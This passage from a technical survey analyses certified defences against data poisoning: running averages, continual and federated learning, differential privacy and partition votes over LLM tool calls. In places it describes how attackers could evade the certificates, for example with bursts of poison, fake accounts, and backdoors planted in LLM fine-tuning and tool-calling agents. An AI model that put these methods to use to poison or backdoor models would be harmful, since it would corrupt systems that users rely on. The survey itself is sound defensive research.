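It helps to think of $\lambda(\theta)$ as damage in storage. An attacker may accept a low loss now in order to move the weights somewhere more harmful, and $\lambda$ gives credit for that move. $B$ is the most the attacker can gain in one step, counting both the loss collected and the change in storage. Adding up $T$ steps cancels all the stored amounts except the first and the last:

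$$\text{average loss}\ \le\ B+\frac{\lambda(\theta_1)-\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta_{T+1})]}{T}.$$

If $\lambda$ is never negative, the last term is at most $\lambda(\theta_1)/T$, which goes to zero. Bose and colleagues prove the theorem with linear-programming duality, but this argument gives the same bound.

A poor choice of $\lambda$ gives a bound that is true but useless. With $\lambda=0$, for example, $B$ is the highest loss that any weights could have. Under a technical condition, the best $\lambda$ makes $B$ equal to the damage done by the strongest possible attack.

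### The running average, step by step

Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a stream with the rule $\theta'=0.9\,\theta+0.1\,z$, where $\theta$ is the current estimate and $z$ is the new sample. The true mean is 0 and honest samples have a variance of 1. An attacker supplies 1% of the samples, each of which must be within 10 of the true mean. The loss is the squared error $\theta^2$, and $v$ is its long-run average.

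Without an attack, squaring the update rule and averaging gives $v=0.81v+0.01$, so $v=0.01/0.19=0.053$.

Now suppose the attacker always sends 10. The average sample is then 0.1, and the estimate also settles around 0.1. The mean square of a sample is $0.99\times1+0.01\times100=1.99$. This gives

$$v=0.81v+2(0.9)(0.1)(0.1)(0.1)+0.01\times1.99,$$

so $v=0.0217/0.19=0.114$. No attack that ignores the current estimate can do better in the long run.

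A dynamic attacker can send 10 when the estimate is above the true mean and −10 when it is below, so each poisoned sample adds to the existing error. The middle term becomes $0.018$ times the average distance between the estimate and the true mean. If the honest samples follow a normal distribution, that distance is about 0.255 and $v$ is about 0.129.

For the certificate, take $\lambda(\theta)=A\theta^2$. The worst poisoned sample has size 10 and the same sign as $\theta$, so the expression in Theorem 1 becomes

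$$-(0.19A-1)\,\theta^2+0.018A\,|\theta|+0.0199A.$$

This has a finite maximum only if $0.19A>1$. Maximising over $\theta$ gives

$$B=\frac{0.000081A^2}{0.19A-1}+0.0199A.$$

With $A=6$, the bound is $0.0208+0.1194=0.140$. The best value of $A$, about 6.03, gives the same bound to three decimal places. Other values are valid but can give weaker bounds, such as 0.164 for $A=5.5$ and 0.208 for $A=10$.

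| Attack | Long-run mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.053 |
| Always send 10 | 0.114 |
| Push the estimate further from the true mean | about 0.129 |
| Any attack (certificate) | at most 0.140 |

The certificate is slightly loose because an attack could reach the certified bound only by keeping the estimate exactly 0.37 from the true mean at all times, and the real estimate fluctuates.

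### Noise, images and ratings

Bose and colleagues also used their certificates to choose a learner's settings. They minimised a weighted sum of the learner's loss on clean data and its certificate, averaged over datasets similar to the one it would face.

In their first experiment, they estimated means in 20 dimensions and added random noise to every update as the defence. They tuned the shape of the noise on ten random normal distributions and tested it on 50 others. They report that the defence did significantly better under attack than learning without noise.

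It is unclear why. In their bound, noise enters only through a term that can't be negative, so the formula implies that adding no noise is best. In the one-dimensional example, noise with variance $s$ would raise the certificate by $0.06s$ at $A=6$ and the error without an attack by $0.053s$.

The other experiments used linear classifiers with hinge loss and a penalty $\sigma$ on large weights. The penalty shrinks the weights at every update, so their length cannot exceed $1/\sigma$, which limits where an attacker can steer them. The exact maximum in Theorem 1 is hard to compute for this loss, so Bose and colleagues used an upper bound that is easier to compute. The resulting certificate is still valid but may be looser.

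The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of samples poisoned. A pretrained network converted each image into 30 features. For the task of telling MNIST 1s from 7s, the learning rate and $\sigma$ were tuned on other pairs of digits, such as 4s and 9s. The three attacks were one large gradient step towards a higher loss, several small steps, and flipping the label of an arbitrary sample. The damage from the strongest attack always stayed below the certified bound.

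That has to happen if the proof is right. The gap between the attack results and the certified bound is more informative. But these attacks are simple and, unlike Zhang and colleagues' attacker, do not plan several steps ahead, so the real worst case could lie anywhere in that gap.

The last experiment is the closest to how companies train chatbots. It uses HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Bose and colleagues extracted features from each prompt and response with BERT, an older pretrained language model, and trained a linear reward model to predict the rating. Poorly chosen settings left the reward model more vulnerable, as measured by both the certificates and actual attacks.

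A certificate of this kind covers the linear reward model but not a chatbot trained with it. Like other certificates that rely on pretrained features, it requires the pretrained model, here BERT, to be free of poison. The data used to select and scale the 30 features must also be free of poison.

### Bursts of poison and single errors

These restrictions give the operator a guarantee that does not expire. An attacker who supplies 1% of the stream forever would eventually exceed any fixed limit on samples or months, but the bound on the running average stays at 0.140.

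However, the attacker cannot choose when to poison samples. Bose and colleagues justify the constant poisoning rate by imagining a large population of users, a small share of whom are malicious. But malicious users can coordinate. Suppose the attacker sends 100 poisoned samples in a row and then nothing for 9,900 steps. The overall rate is still 1%, but the estimate climbs almost to 10 during each burst, and the long-run mean squared error is about 0.96, nearly seven times the certified bound.

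The guarantee also covers only the average, so it does not protect any single prediction. One poisoned sample can move the running average by 1 in a single step, so the squared error right after that step can easily be above 1.

"Long-run" can mean a very long time. In the classifiers, the influence of old samples fades over roughly $1/(\eta\sigma)$ updates, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Across the settings Bose and colleagues searched, this ranges from about 3,300 to 6.7 million updates. They leave deep networks to future work and suggest that AI systems might help choose good values of $\lambda$.

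### A game over many tasks

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* studies a similar contest, but the learner receives a whole task at a time. After task $t$, the new weights minimise

$$\text{loss on task }t+\tfrac12\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2_{H_t},$$

where the second term penalises moving away from the previous weights. The defender chooses the penalty $H_t$. The attacker knows the current weights and the task's data, and adds a perturbation whose expected squared size is at most $M$. The attacker tries to maximise the excess error over all tasks so far and the defender tries to minimise it, so this is a zero-sum game.

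The attacker can spend the budget on shifting the data in one direction or on adding noise that averages zero. A one-dimensional example from the proof shows how different the results are. Each task provides one noisy measurement of an unknown number, and the learner takes a weighted average:

$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)\times\text{measurement}.$$

If the attacker adds $\Delta$ to every measurement, the expected error $m_t$ follows

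$$m_t-\Delta=c_t\,(m_{t-1}-\Delta).$$

If the influence of the learner's initial guess gradually fades to zero, its expected error approaches $\Delta$. Otherwise, part of the initial error remains even without an attack. No choice of penalty solves this, because the poisoned data look exactly as they would if the true number were higher by $\Delta$.

A learner can average out noise by weighting all tasks equally, which leaves a squared error of $M/T$ when the noise in each of $T$ tasks has variance $M$. The table compares the two attacks with the same budget, $M=1$.

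| Number of tasks, all poisoned | Squared error from a shift of 1 | Squared error from noise with variance 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Noise prevents convergence only if $M$ grows at least as fast as the number of tasks.

The constant attack on the running average raises the squared error by 0.062, of which 0.01 comes from the shift in the mean and 0.052 from extra variance. A learner that weighted every sample equally would eventually remove the extra variance but never the shift.

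The attacker who pushes the estimate further from the true mean sends samples that average zero over time. The attack still counts as a shift in this theory, because noise must average zero given everything the attacker knows, including the current model.

Shifts are less dangerous if the attacker can poison only $K$ tasks, however strongly. With the detector described earlier, which rejects tasks after abnormal weight updates, the final squared error is at most of order $K^2/(\delta T)$, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of a false alarm over $T$ tasks. To keep false alarms this rare, the threshold has to grow like $\sqrt{T/\delta}$, and attacks of that size can go undetected. Each task has a weight of about $1/T$ in the final model, so $K$ such attacks move it by about $K/\sqrt{\delta T}$, and squaring this gives the bound. If the attacker poisons twice as many tasks, the same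 guarantee requires four times as many tasks in total.

The proof covers linear regression in which every task has the same true weights and the attacker changes only labels. In the experiments, the researchers split CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks and trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen image network. They poisoned ten of the tasks by adding 10 to each of the 768 features. The detector detected all ten, and accuracy stayed close to what it was without an attack. The detector also detected every attack on a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

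However, these attacks were not designed to evade the defence, unlike Koh and colleagues' attacks on outlier filters. The experiments also used a simpler alarm rule than the one in the theorem.

If every task may contain bounded noise, rejecting suspicious tasks would discard nearly all of them. The proposed defence instead adjusts the penalty in each direction of the weights. With the usual penalty, the direction that the data measure least well can determine the attacker's effect. The adjusted penalty lowers the error bound by spreading sensitivity to the attack over several directions. However, the proof requires strong assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

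### Voting against a dynamic attacker

Most of the earlier papers present the attack as finished before training starts, but several of their proofs also cover a dynamic attacker.

Suppose a defence takes a vote among models trained on hash-based partitions of the data, and an attacker inserts ten samples over a year, studying the latest model before sending each one. The final dataset is ten insertions away from the clean one, and a certificate with a radius of ten covers every such dataset. Studying the model helps the attacker choose among these datasets but doesn't let the attacker produce one that the certificate doesn't cover.

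The same reasoning applies to Finite Aggregation, run-off elections and votes among monthly models. It also applies to interval bounds on the weights, for which Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture, starting weights, data and settings.

If a defence uses random subsets or random noise, the operator has to draw them again after the last sample arrives, for the reason given earlier for bagging.

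### Honest data that depends on the model

Every guarantee in the previous three paragraphs assumes that honest users would have sent the same data without the attack. This is often false, because an attack that changes the model can also change what honest users send. For example, if a spam filter hides an email in the junk folder, the recipient may never label it. Composer, the coding model mentioned at the start, learns almost entirely from interactions with its current version.

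Suppose a partition vote has a radius of 249 on an important question. On another question, where the vote is very close, a single poisoned sample changes the answer. As a result, 125 honest users send a correction instead of the approval they would have sent. Each altered sample counts as two changes to the dataset, so the total is 251, including the poisoned sample. This exceeds the radius, so the certificate no longer applies, even though the attacker sent only one sample.

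The counting argument can still hold when the model's answers influence the data users send later, provided the poison changes none of those answers. If every answer users have seen is certified against all the poison sent so far, a copy of the service without the poison would have given the same answers. Honest users would then have sent both copies the same data, so the next certificate is valid too. This holds only if users see just the answer, because poison can change the vote count or a confidence score without changing which answer wins.

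This argument fails at the first uncertified answer. On CIFAR-10, a vote among 50 models gave a correct and certified answer on only 46% of test images at a budget of ten, so a similar service would probably lose its guarantee almost immediately. Refusing to learn from feedback on uncertified answers does not fully solve the problem, because poison can also change which answers are certified, and the two copies might then discard different samples.

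Feedback can also break the certificate for the running average. Suppose honest samples are centred halfway between the true mean and the current estimate, because people partly repeat what the model tells them. The mean squared error without an attack rises from 0.053 to 0.103. If the attacker always sends 10, the error reaches 0.238, above the certified bound of 0.140.

Theorem 1 itself allows for such feedback, because the proof works for any rule that determines the next weights. Including this feedback in the calculation changes the certificate to 0.303. But the operator would have to know how strongly people follow the model, and the certificate could be false if the operator's estimate is too low.

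## Certificates that count users instead of samples

A certificate against nine poisoned samples is of little use if one person can submit thousands. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used posts by 80,000 Reddit users, who averaged 247 posts each. If an operator hashes these posts into 500 partitions and trains a base model on each, a prediction on which all 500 models agree is safe against at most 250 inserted posts, about as many as one average user writes.

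The operator can hash each author's user ID instead. All of one user's posts then go to the same partition, so a malicious user can change only one vote. A unanimous vote among 500 models is safe against 250 malicious users, who would have written about 62,000 posts at the average rate.

The proof and the radius formula are the same as for Levine and Feizi's partition vote, with users in place of samples. In their vote, an altered sample counts as two changes, but here a user who turns malicious counts as only one, because the user's ID stays the same.

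A user budget also suits a model that keeps learning. In the earlier comparison, an attacker who inserted one sample a day for two years exceeded both the sample budget and the time budget. Under a user budget, that attacker counts as one user as long as all the samples come from one account.

### Votes among groups of clients

Researchers have developed user-level certificates most fully for federated learning. In each round, the participants, called clients, send their weight changes to a server, which averages them. Because a malicious client can send any numbers, a single one can completely control the shared model under plain averaging, so no prediction can be certified against even one malicious client.

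Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train many shared models, each with a random group of $k$ clients, and take a vote. This is bagging with clients in place of samples. If $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious, the winner's lead in vote share must exceed twice the probability that a group contains at least one of them:

$$p_A-p_B>2\left(1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right).$$

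"Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients" spread the MNIST digits over 1,000 simulated clients and trained 500 models on ten clients each. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61. Even if all 500 models agree, the confidence calculation can prove a vote share of only about 97%, and the formula requires more than that to certify a prediction against 61 malicious clients.

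The second dataset, HAR, contains phone-sensor readings from 30 people, and the task is to tell which of six activities a person is doing. There are only 435 possible groups of two, so Cao and colleagues trained a model for each one and needed no confidence calculation. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine malicious people, because more than half of the pairs include at least one of the nine.

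*FLCert* adds a version that hashes user IDs into separate groups. With 1,000 MNIST clients in 500 groups, it certified 81% accuracy against 100 malicious clients when every client had a similar mix of digits, and 74% when the mix varied between clients. The 2021 experiment certified nothing against that many malicious clients, mainly because its groups were five times as large and so more likely to include one.

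The next table shows the maximum number of malicious clients that the hashed version could cover in each of Cao and colleagues' set-ups. These figures are calculated from the voting formula, assuming a unanimous vote that also wins ties.

| Data | Clients | Groups | Most malicious clients covered | Share of clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 25% |
| HAR | 30 | 15 | 7 | 23% |
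| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| Reddit | 80,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.3% |

The Reddit figure is a small share because the number of groups did not grow with the number of users. More groups would raise it, but, as usual, each prediction would then require running more models.

Clients do no extra work, since each belongs to only one group. A group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single model trained by all clients. When Cao and colleagues limited communication to what the single model would have used, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 73%, one percentage point below its maximum.

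The operator can probably keep updating each group's model without retraining it from scratch. A group with no malicious members receives the same updates in the same order with or without the attack, as long as its update schedule does not depend on other groups and honest users do not change their behaviour in response to the model. This is an inference from the proof, since the experiments trained each group's model only once, on fixed data.

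### One shared model with noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains one model instead of hundreds. After each round, the server scales the weights down if their norm exceeds a limit $\rho$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. To make predictions, it creates 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote.

This certificate requires the operator to assume a number of malicious clients, and the theorem then gives the largest change to each poisoned sample that the prediction can withstand. If the malicious clients are all alike, doubling their number halves this limit. The proof also requires a convex loss and assumes that the malicious clients each attack once, all in the same round, and scale up their updates by a known factor. Xie and colleagues tested the certificate with logistic regression on MNIST, the larger handwriting dataset EMNIST and loan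 records.

A real client does not have to respect these limits. Cao and colleagues therefore give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against one client who may do anything. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a stronger backdoor attack. Adding enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

CRFL's theorem does have one advantage for models that keep updating, since it proves that the effect of poisoning fades. Each clean round after the attack multiplies the bound on the difference between the clean and poisoned models by $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$, which is less than 1, so a backdoor of any size would be harmless after enough clean rounds.

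In practice the fading is far too slow. With the default values Cao and colleagues used, $\rho=15$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the factor is indistinguishable from 1. If $\rho$ were twice $\sigma$, the factor would be 0.954, and 100 clean rounds would make the certified change about ten times as large. But the noise on each weight would then be half the maximum length allowed for the whole weight vector, which would probably make the model useless.

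### Differential privacy as a certificate

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Its purpose is to stop anyone from working out what that data was, but the same limit restricts a person who sends poison. A randomised training method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $E$ of possible models,

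$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one neighbour's data can make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely. Most practical methods also allow a small extra probability, $\delta$, on the right-hand side.

The guarantee depends on how "neighbouring" datasets are defined. At sample level they differ in one sample, and at user level they can differ in all of one user's samples. In the Reddit data, if a method has $\varepsilon=0.1$ per post, a user with 247 posts has a combined $\varepsilon$ of 24.7, which allows a probability to change by a factor of up to about 50 billion.

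To get a user-level guarantee, the server limits the length of each user's weight change, sums the changes and then adds Gaussian noise. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri already use differentially private federated learning.

The certificate takes three steps. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a newly trained model chooses the top class and the runner-up.

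1. If $k$ users are malicious, they can change any probability by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.
2. The top class therefore keeps a probability of at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_A$, and the runner-up gets at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p_B$.
3. The top class still wins if the first number is larger than the second, which means

$$k<\frac{\ln(p_A/p_B)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.05$, then $\ln(p_A/p_B)=2.89$. The prediction is safe against up to 14 malicious users at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and up to 2 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. A $\delta$ of 0.00001 changes neither limit.

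A smaller $\varepsilon$ does not always help, because it requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence and brings $p_A$ and $p_B$ closer. In experiments on images and tweets, Xie and colleagues found that moderately strong privacy certified robustness against the largest number of malicious users, and that this number fell when users' data differed more.

The certificate applies to the most likely answer over random training runs, so the operator has to train many models to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$. With 1,000 unanimous models and the confidence level used earlier for bagging, the certificate covers at most 19 users at $\varepsilon=0.1$. An operator who trains and releases only one model gets a weaker guarantee. If clean training would give a wrong answer with probability 1%, 14 malicious users can raise that to about 4%.

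Differential privacy also gives a distributional certificate. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves that private learners resist an attacker who can poison only a few samples, and its experiments confirm that they become vulnerable when the attacker can poison enough samples. Xie and colleagues extended the bound from samples to users. Suppose an attacker wants to lower some average loss, such as the loss on images with a trigger, measured against the attacker's chosen label. Ignoring $\delta$, $k$ users can reduce this loss to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, halving it takes at least seven users. For a given starting loss, stronger privacy always improves this bound.

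### A year of weekly updates

Suppose an operator updates a model every week with the same users' data, each time at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining updates, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. After 52 weeks the total is 5.2. The formula then gives $k<0.28$, so the certificate does not cover even one malicious user.

Basic composition is very pessimistic because it assumes that the random noise favours the attacker every week. Independent Gaussian noise partly averages out. If the noise is $s$ times as large as the longest permitted contribution from one user, then after $T$ updates the prediction is safe against $k$ users when

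$$\frac{k\sqrt{T}}{s}<\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side, 1.46 in this example, is the same expression as in the *RAB* certificate for noisy images. A weekly $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 with a $\delta$ of 0.00001 requires noise of about $s=31$. The table applies both calculations to the same noise.

| Weekly updates | Users covered, basic composition | Users covered, Gaussian accounting |
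| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | about 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 22 |
| 14 | 1 | 12 |
| 15 | 0 | 11 |
| 52 | 0 | 6 |

A certificate against one malicious user would last about 2,000 weeks. These figures depend on $p_A$ and $p_B$ staying the same all year. To estimate these probabilities, the operator would have to keep many copies of the model and update each one every week with its own noise.

The calculation is harder for DP-SGD, the standard private training method, because each step uses a random part of the data. DP-SGD clips each sample's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the total. In 2023, Liu, Cullen and colleagues published a tighter analysis of attacks that change several samples at once. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena and colleagues, found an error in the proof, which assumed that changing $r$ samples moves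 the total gradient no further than changing one sample can. Changing $r$ samples can move the total $r$ times as far, so certificates based on that analysis could be too large.

Saxena and colleagues corrected the bound and then replaced it with a better one. They record the smallest possible $\delta$ for every value of $\varepsilon$, instead of a single $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ pair, and combine the training steps numerically. They also treat each mixture of insertions and removals separately, because ten insertions do not have the same effect as five insertions and five removals.

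In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each step used an average of 128 of the 50,000 images, with noise three times the clipping limit. They found that noise this strong acts almost like ordinary Gaussian noise. By that approximation, a prediction with $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.05$ would stay safe against about 30 inserted or removed images after eight passes through the data. This guarantee still counts samples, and a user-level version would have to draw users at random and clip each user's whole contribution.

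The operator can avoid some of the accumulation by using each person's data less often. If each user takes part in only one update, each user's $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1 however many updates follow, and the certificate covers 14 malicious users over the model's lifetime. If each user takes part in four updates, the certificate covers three malicious users under basic composition.

Differential privacy has an advantage over voting when honest users react to the model. With voting, one changed answer can alter what many honest users send next, and the certificate then has to count all of them. The composition rules for differential privacy allow later data to depend on earlier noisy models, so honest users' reactions use no extra budget as long as the attacker influences them only through the released models. This follows from the general theory, but none of the experiments above tested it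 with real feedback.

### Fake accounts

Every number in this section is a count of accounts, but one attacker can control many accounts. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker can simulate many smartphones on one powerful computer, and *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* makes the same objection to budgets based on counting. If a certificate covers 250 users and a fake account costs one dollar, an attacker can exceed the limit for $251. If each account requires a paid subscription of $20 a month, the same attack costs over $5,000.

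The proof covers attacks that use up to a certain number of accounts, so the security of the service depends on how much it costs an attacker to get another one. None of the certificates includes an estimate of that cost. The attacker may also use stolen accounts, whose price is unrelated to how hard it is to register a new one.

An operator could hash something scarcer than the user ID, such as a payment card or an employer. Accounts that share a card would then share one vote. The voting proof would still hold, with cards as the unit, but an attacker who can get many cards would have the same advantage as before.

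The operator can also wait several months before learning from a new account. This slows an attack and gives the operator time to find fake accounts, but it does not stop a patient attacker. Closing a fake account does not undo the effect its data has already had on its group's model, so the operator also has to retrain that model without the data.

### A model for one user

An operator can also train a separate model for each user, or a separate adapter, which is a small set of extra weights attached to a shared model. If the shared weights stay frozen, one user's data can't affect another user's answers. This holds however many fake accounts an attacker creates, and the protection doesn't depend on voting or added noise. It ends if the operator later merges the adapters or trains the next shared model on everyone's data.

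Separation doesn't protect users from poison in their own data. An assistant may learn from emails, shared documents and web pages that its user didn't write. A budget that counts malicious users is then meaningless, because the only account involved belongs to the victim. The operator has to go back to counting samples or sources, with far less data.

In HAR, one person has about 257 training examples. Splitting these into ten partitions would leave each base model with about 26, or roughly four per activity. Even if all ten models agreed, the prediction would be safe against at most five inserted examples. If the operator divides documents into passages and counts each passage as a sample, an attacker could exceed that limit with one long document.

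Hashing by sender or website would limit each source to one vote. But a user who hears from 20 sources could have at most 20 base models, each trained on a single source, and the radius could be at most ten sources. Many preferences and facts would appear in only one source, so the ensemble would usually fail to learn them, for the same reason it fails on the facts with few observations discussed earlier.

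Noise works no better at this scale. The weekly updates above needed noise about 31 times as large as the longest permitted contribution. Averaging over 80,000 users reduces the noise on each weight to 0.04% of that length, but averaging over 257 examples reduces it only to 12%. In an adapter with a million weights, a contribution of the maximum length typically changes each weight by only 0.1% of that length, so with 257 examples the noise would be more than 100 times as large as the change the model is supposed to learn.

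These calculations apply the proofs to a case that their papers did not test, and a method designed for small personal datasets might do better. A model shared by one organisation would be easier to protect. If 40 employees were split into 20 pairs, a unanimous vote could protect against up to ten malicious employees, but not against a poisoned document that all 40 had opened.

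## Certifying the text and tool calls of language models

The certificates described so far cover either a single output, such as a class or a rating, or an average loss. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Ghitu and Wicker describe the certificates they published in February 2026 as the first for generated text. They fine-tune many copies of a language model on separate partitions of the data and choose the answer by a vote among the copies.

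Other certificates for language models address related problems. According to Ghitu and Wicker, earlier methods protect text classifiers against trigger words, or protect answers against corrupted documents that the model retrieves. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies generated output, but against changes to the input rather than to the training data.

### Why one certificate per token is not enough

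Suppose an operator applies an ordinary partition vote to each token of a lab instruction. The tenth token has a certified radius of 50, but the third has a radius of two. An attacker with three poisoned samples may be able to change the third token. The models then predict the tenth token from a different context, so its radius of 50 no longer applies.

If the operator instead treated every possible answer as a class, no answer would get many votes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens, and models will word the same content differently.

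Ghitu and Wicker separate two properties that coincide for most classifiers:

- An answer is stable at a given budget if no attack within that budget can change any of its tokens.
- It is valid if no attack within that budget can make the model produce a harmful output that the defender has named.

In one of their examples, a model recommends cleaning a surface with bleach and water. An attack that changes the first word from "You" to "To" breaks stability but is harmless, while one that adds ammonia to the mixture is dangerous. Stability matters more for a lab protocol, where changing 2.3 g to 2.2 g may ruin the experiment.

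A validity certificate covers only the outputs on the defender's list. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "add ammonia to the bleach". A defender can list every tool an agent must not call, but cannot list every way of giving bad advice.

### Moving votes to a harmful token

The usual voting formula is enough to certify the stability of a single token. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which counts how many votes an attacker would have to move to a particular target token. As before, they assume that one poisoned sample can change one model's vote to any token.

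The most efficient attack always takes a vote from whichever token is currently in the lead and gives it to the target. Let $v_t$ be the target's votes at the start and $v_c$ the votes of each other token $c$. If the target loses ties, the attacker needs the smallest $m$ for which

$$\sum_{c\neq t}\max\big(0,\;v_c-(v_t+m-1)\big)\le m.$$

The left side is the number of votes the other tokens must lose for all of them to fall behind the target. The right side is the number of votes the attacker has taken from them.

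Suppose 20 models vote on the next token of an agent's tool call, and the defender wants to rule out "delete":

| Votes moved | read | list | search | delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The attacker needs seven poisoned samples to make "delete" win, so the vote is safe from "delete" at a budget of six. It isn't stable even at a budget of one, because a single changed vote can put "list" ahead of "read". Comparing "delete" only with the leading token would certify safety only up to a budget of four, because five changed votes are enough for "delete" to beat "read" by 5 to 4, even though "list" would still win with eight.

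Agreement among the models helps here too. If all 20 vote for "read", the attacker has to change 11 votes. If the votes split evenly among four tokens, changing five is enough, and if every model chooses a different token, changing two is enough.

The algorithm printed in the paper appears to return the target's final number of votes, not the number moved to it. That would overstate the radius whenever the target starts with some votes. The paper's formula for conversations does subtract those starting votes. If the experiments used the printed version, some of the validity results below are too high.

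### Longer answers and conversations

To certify a longer answer, the models vote on one token at a time and add each winner to their shared context before the next vote. If the attacker's budget is too small to change the first token, the context for the second vote stays the same, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The whole answer is therefore stable up to the smallest radius among its tokens. If four tokens have radii of 8, 5, 2 and 6, the full answer has a radius of 2, but its first two tokens together have a radius of 5.

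For each position in a harmful sentence, the defender puts the preceding tokens into the context and counts the votes an attacker would have to switch to the sentence's next token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest count over all positions. This is cautious, because an attacker who wants that exact sentence has to win the vote at every position, so the largest count would also be a valid bound.

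Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one token before any can start the next. Instead, each model can write several tokens before they vote on whole phrases. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes about a fifth as much computation. But longer phrases split the vote more, and in the extreme case every model writes a different phrase.

In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees for the first ten tokens were similar to those from token voting, and later phrases had larger radii. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models often defaulted to a standard refusal, and that having little data per partition made this more common. A large radius can therefore mean that the models learned very little from the fine-tuning data.

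In a conversation, an attacker may have to win several votes. If the user replies "Are you sure?", the attack fails unless the model repeats the harmful answer. Suppose seven models take part and ties go to the safe answer:

| | Vote for the safe answer | Vote for the harmful answer | Vote for something else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First turn | models 1, 2, 3 | models 4, 5 | models 6, 7 |
| Second turn | models 4, 5, 6 | models 1, 2 | models 3, 7 |

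The attacker can win either turn with one poisoned sample, by changing the vote of a model that gave the safe answer. Winning both turns takes two poisoned samples, because no model gives the safe answer on both. Ghitu and Wicker use an optimisation solver to find which partitions an attacker would poison to do the most damage over many prompts at once.

### Five hundred models choosing tools

The largest experiment used 50,000 examples of an agent choosing between 150 tools. Ghitu and Wicker split them into 500 partitions of 100 examples each and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on each partition. They trained only adapters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). One version had adapters in every layer, and another, which took less compute, had them only in the last three.

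| | No fine-tuning | Adapters in the last three layers | Adapters in all layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the right tool | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| Median radius | – | 163 | 249 |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 0.3 s | about 25 s | 150 s |

A radius of 249 is 0.5% of the training data and almost the maximum for 500 votes. It covers 249 inserted examples but only 124 altered ones. The defender counted all other valid tool calls as harmful, which makes validity in this test nearly as strict as stability.

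Whether 249 poisoned examples is a lot depends on the attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make a backdoor work on over 90% of prompts containing the trigger. The certificate would cover that attack. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in a tool-calling agent based on Qwen3-4B. None of its 161 training runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The certificate would not cover that many, but a single undefended model already resisted smaller versions of the attack.

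Ghitu and Wicker report the radius separately from accuracy, so their results do not show how many answers were both correct and certified. At least half of the test cases had a radius of 249 or more, and 67% of the answers were correct, so the share that met both conditions could be anywhere from 17% to 67%. The distinction matters because a model can be immune to poisoning and still be inaccurate. No amount of poison in the fine-tuning data can change the answers of the model without fine-tuning, but it chooses the wrong tool 60% of the time. The comparison also leaves out a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much partitioning the data reduces accuracy.

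The 150 seconds come from running 500 models one after another. With 500 GPUs the delay would fall back to 0.3 seconds, but each token would still take roughly as much computing as a single model with 500 billion parameters. Putting adapters only in the last three of the 16 layers makes answers up to 5.9 times as fast, because the first 13 layers are identical in every copy and need to run only once per input.

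### Preference training with 20 partitions

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the training stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. They split HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of answer pairs, into 20 partitions. They trained a copy of the model on each partition with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

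The table shows the results when the models choose each token by run-off election. The first number is the share of prompts for which no attack within the budget can change the first token. The second is the average number of tokens certified as stable, counted from the start of the answer.

| Budget | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
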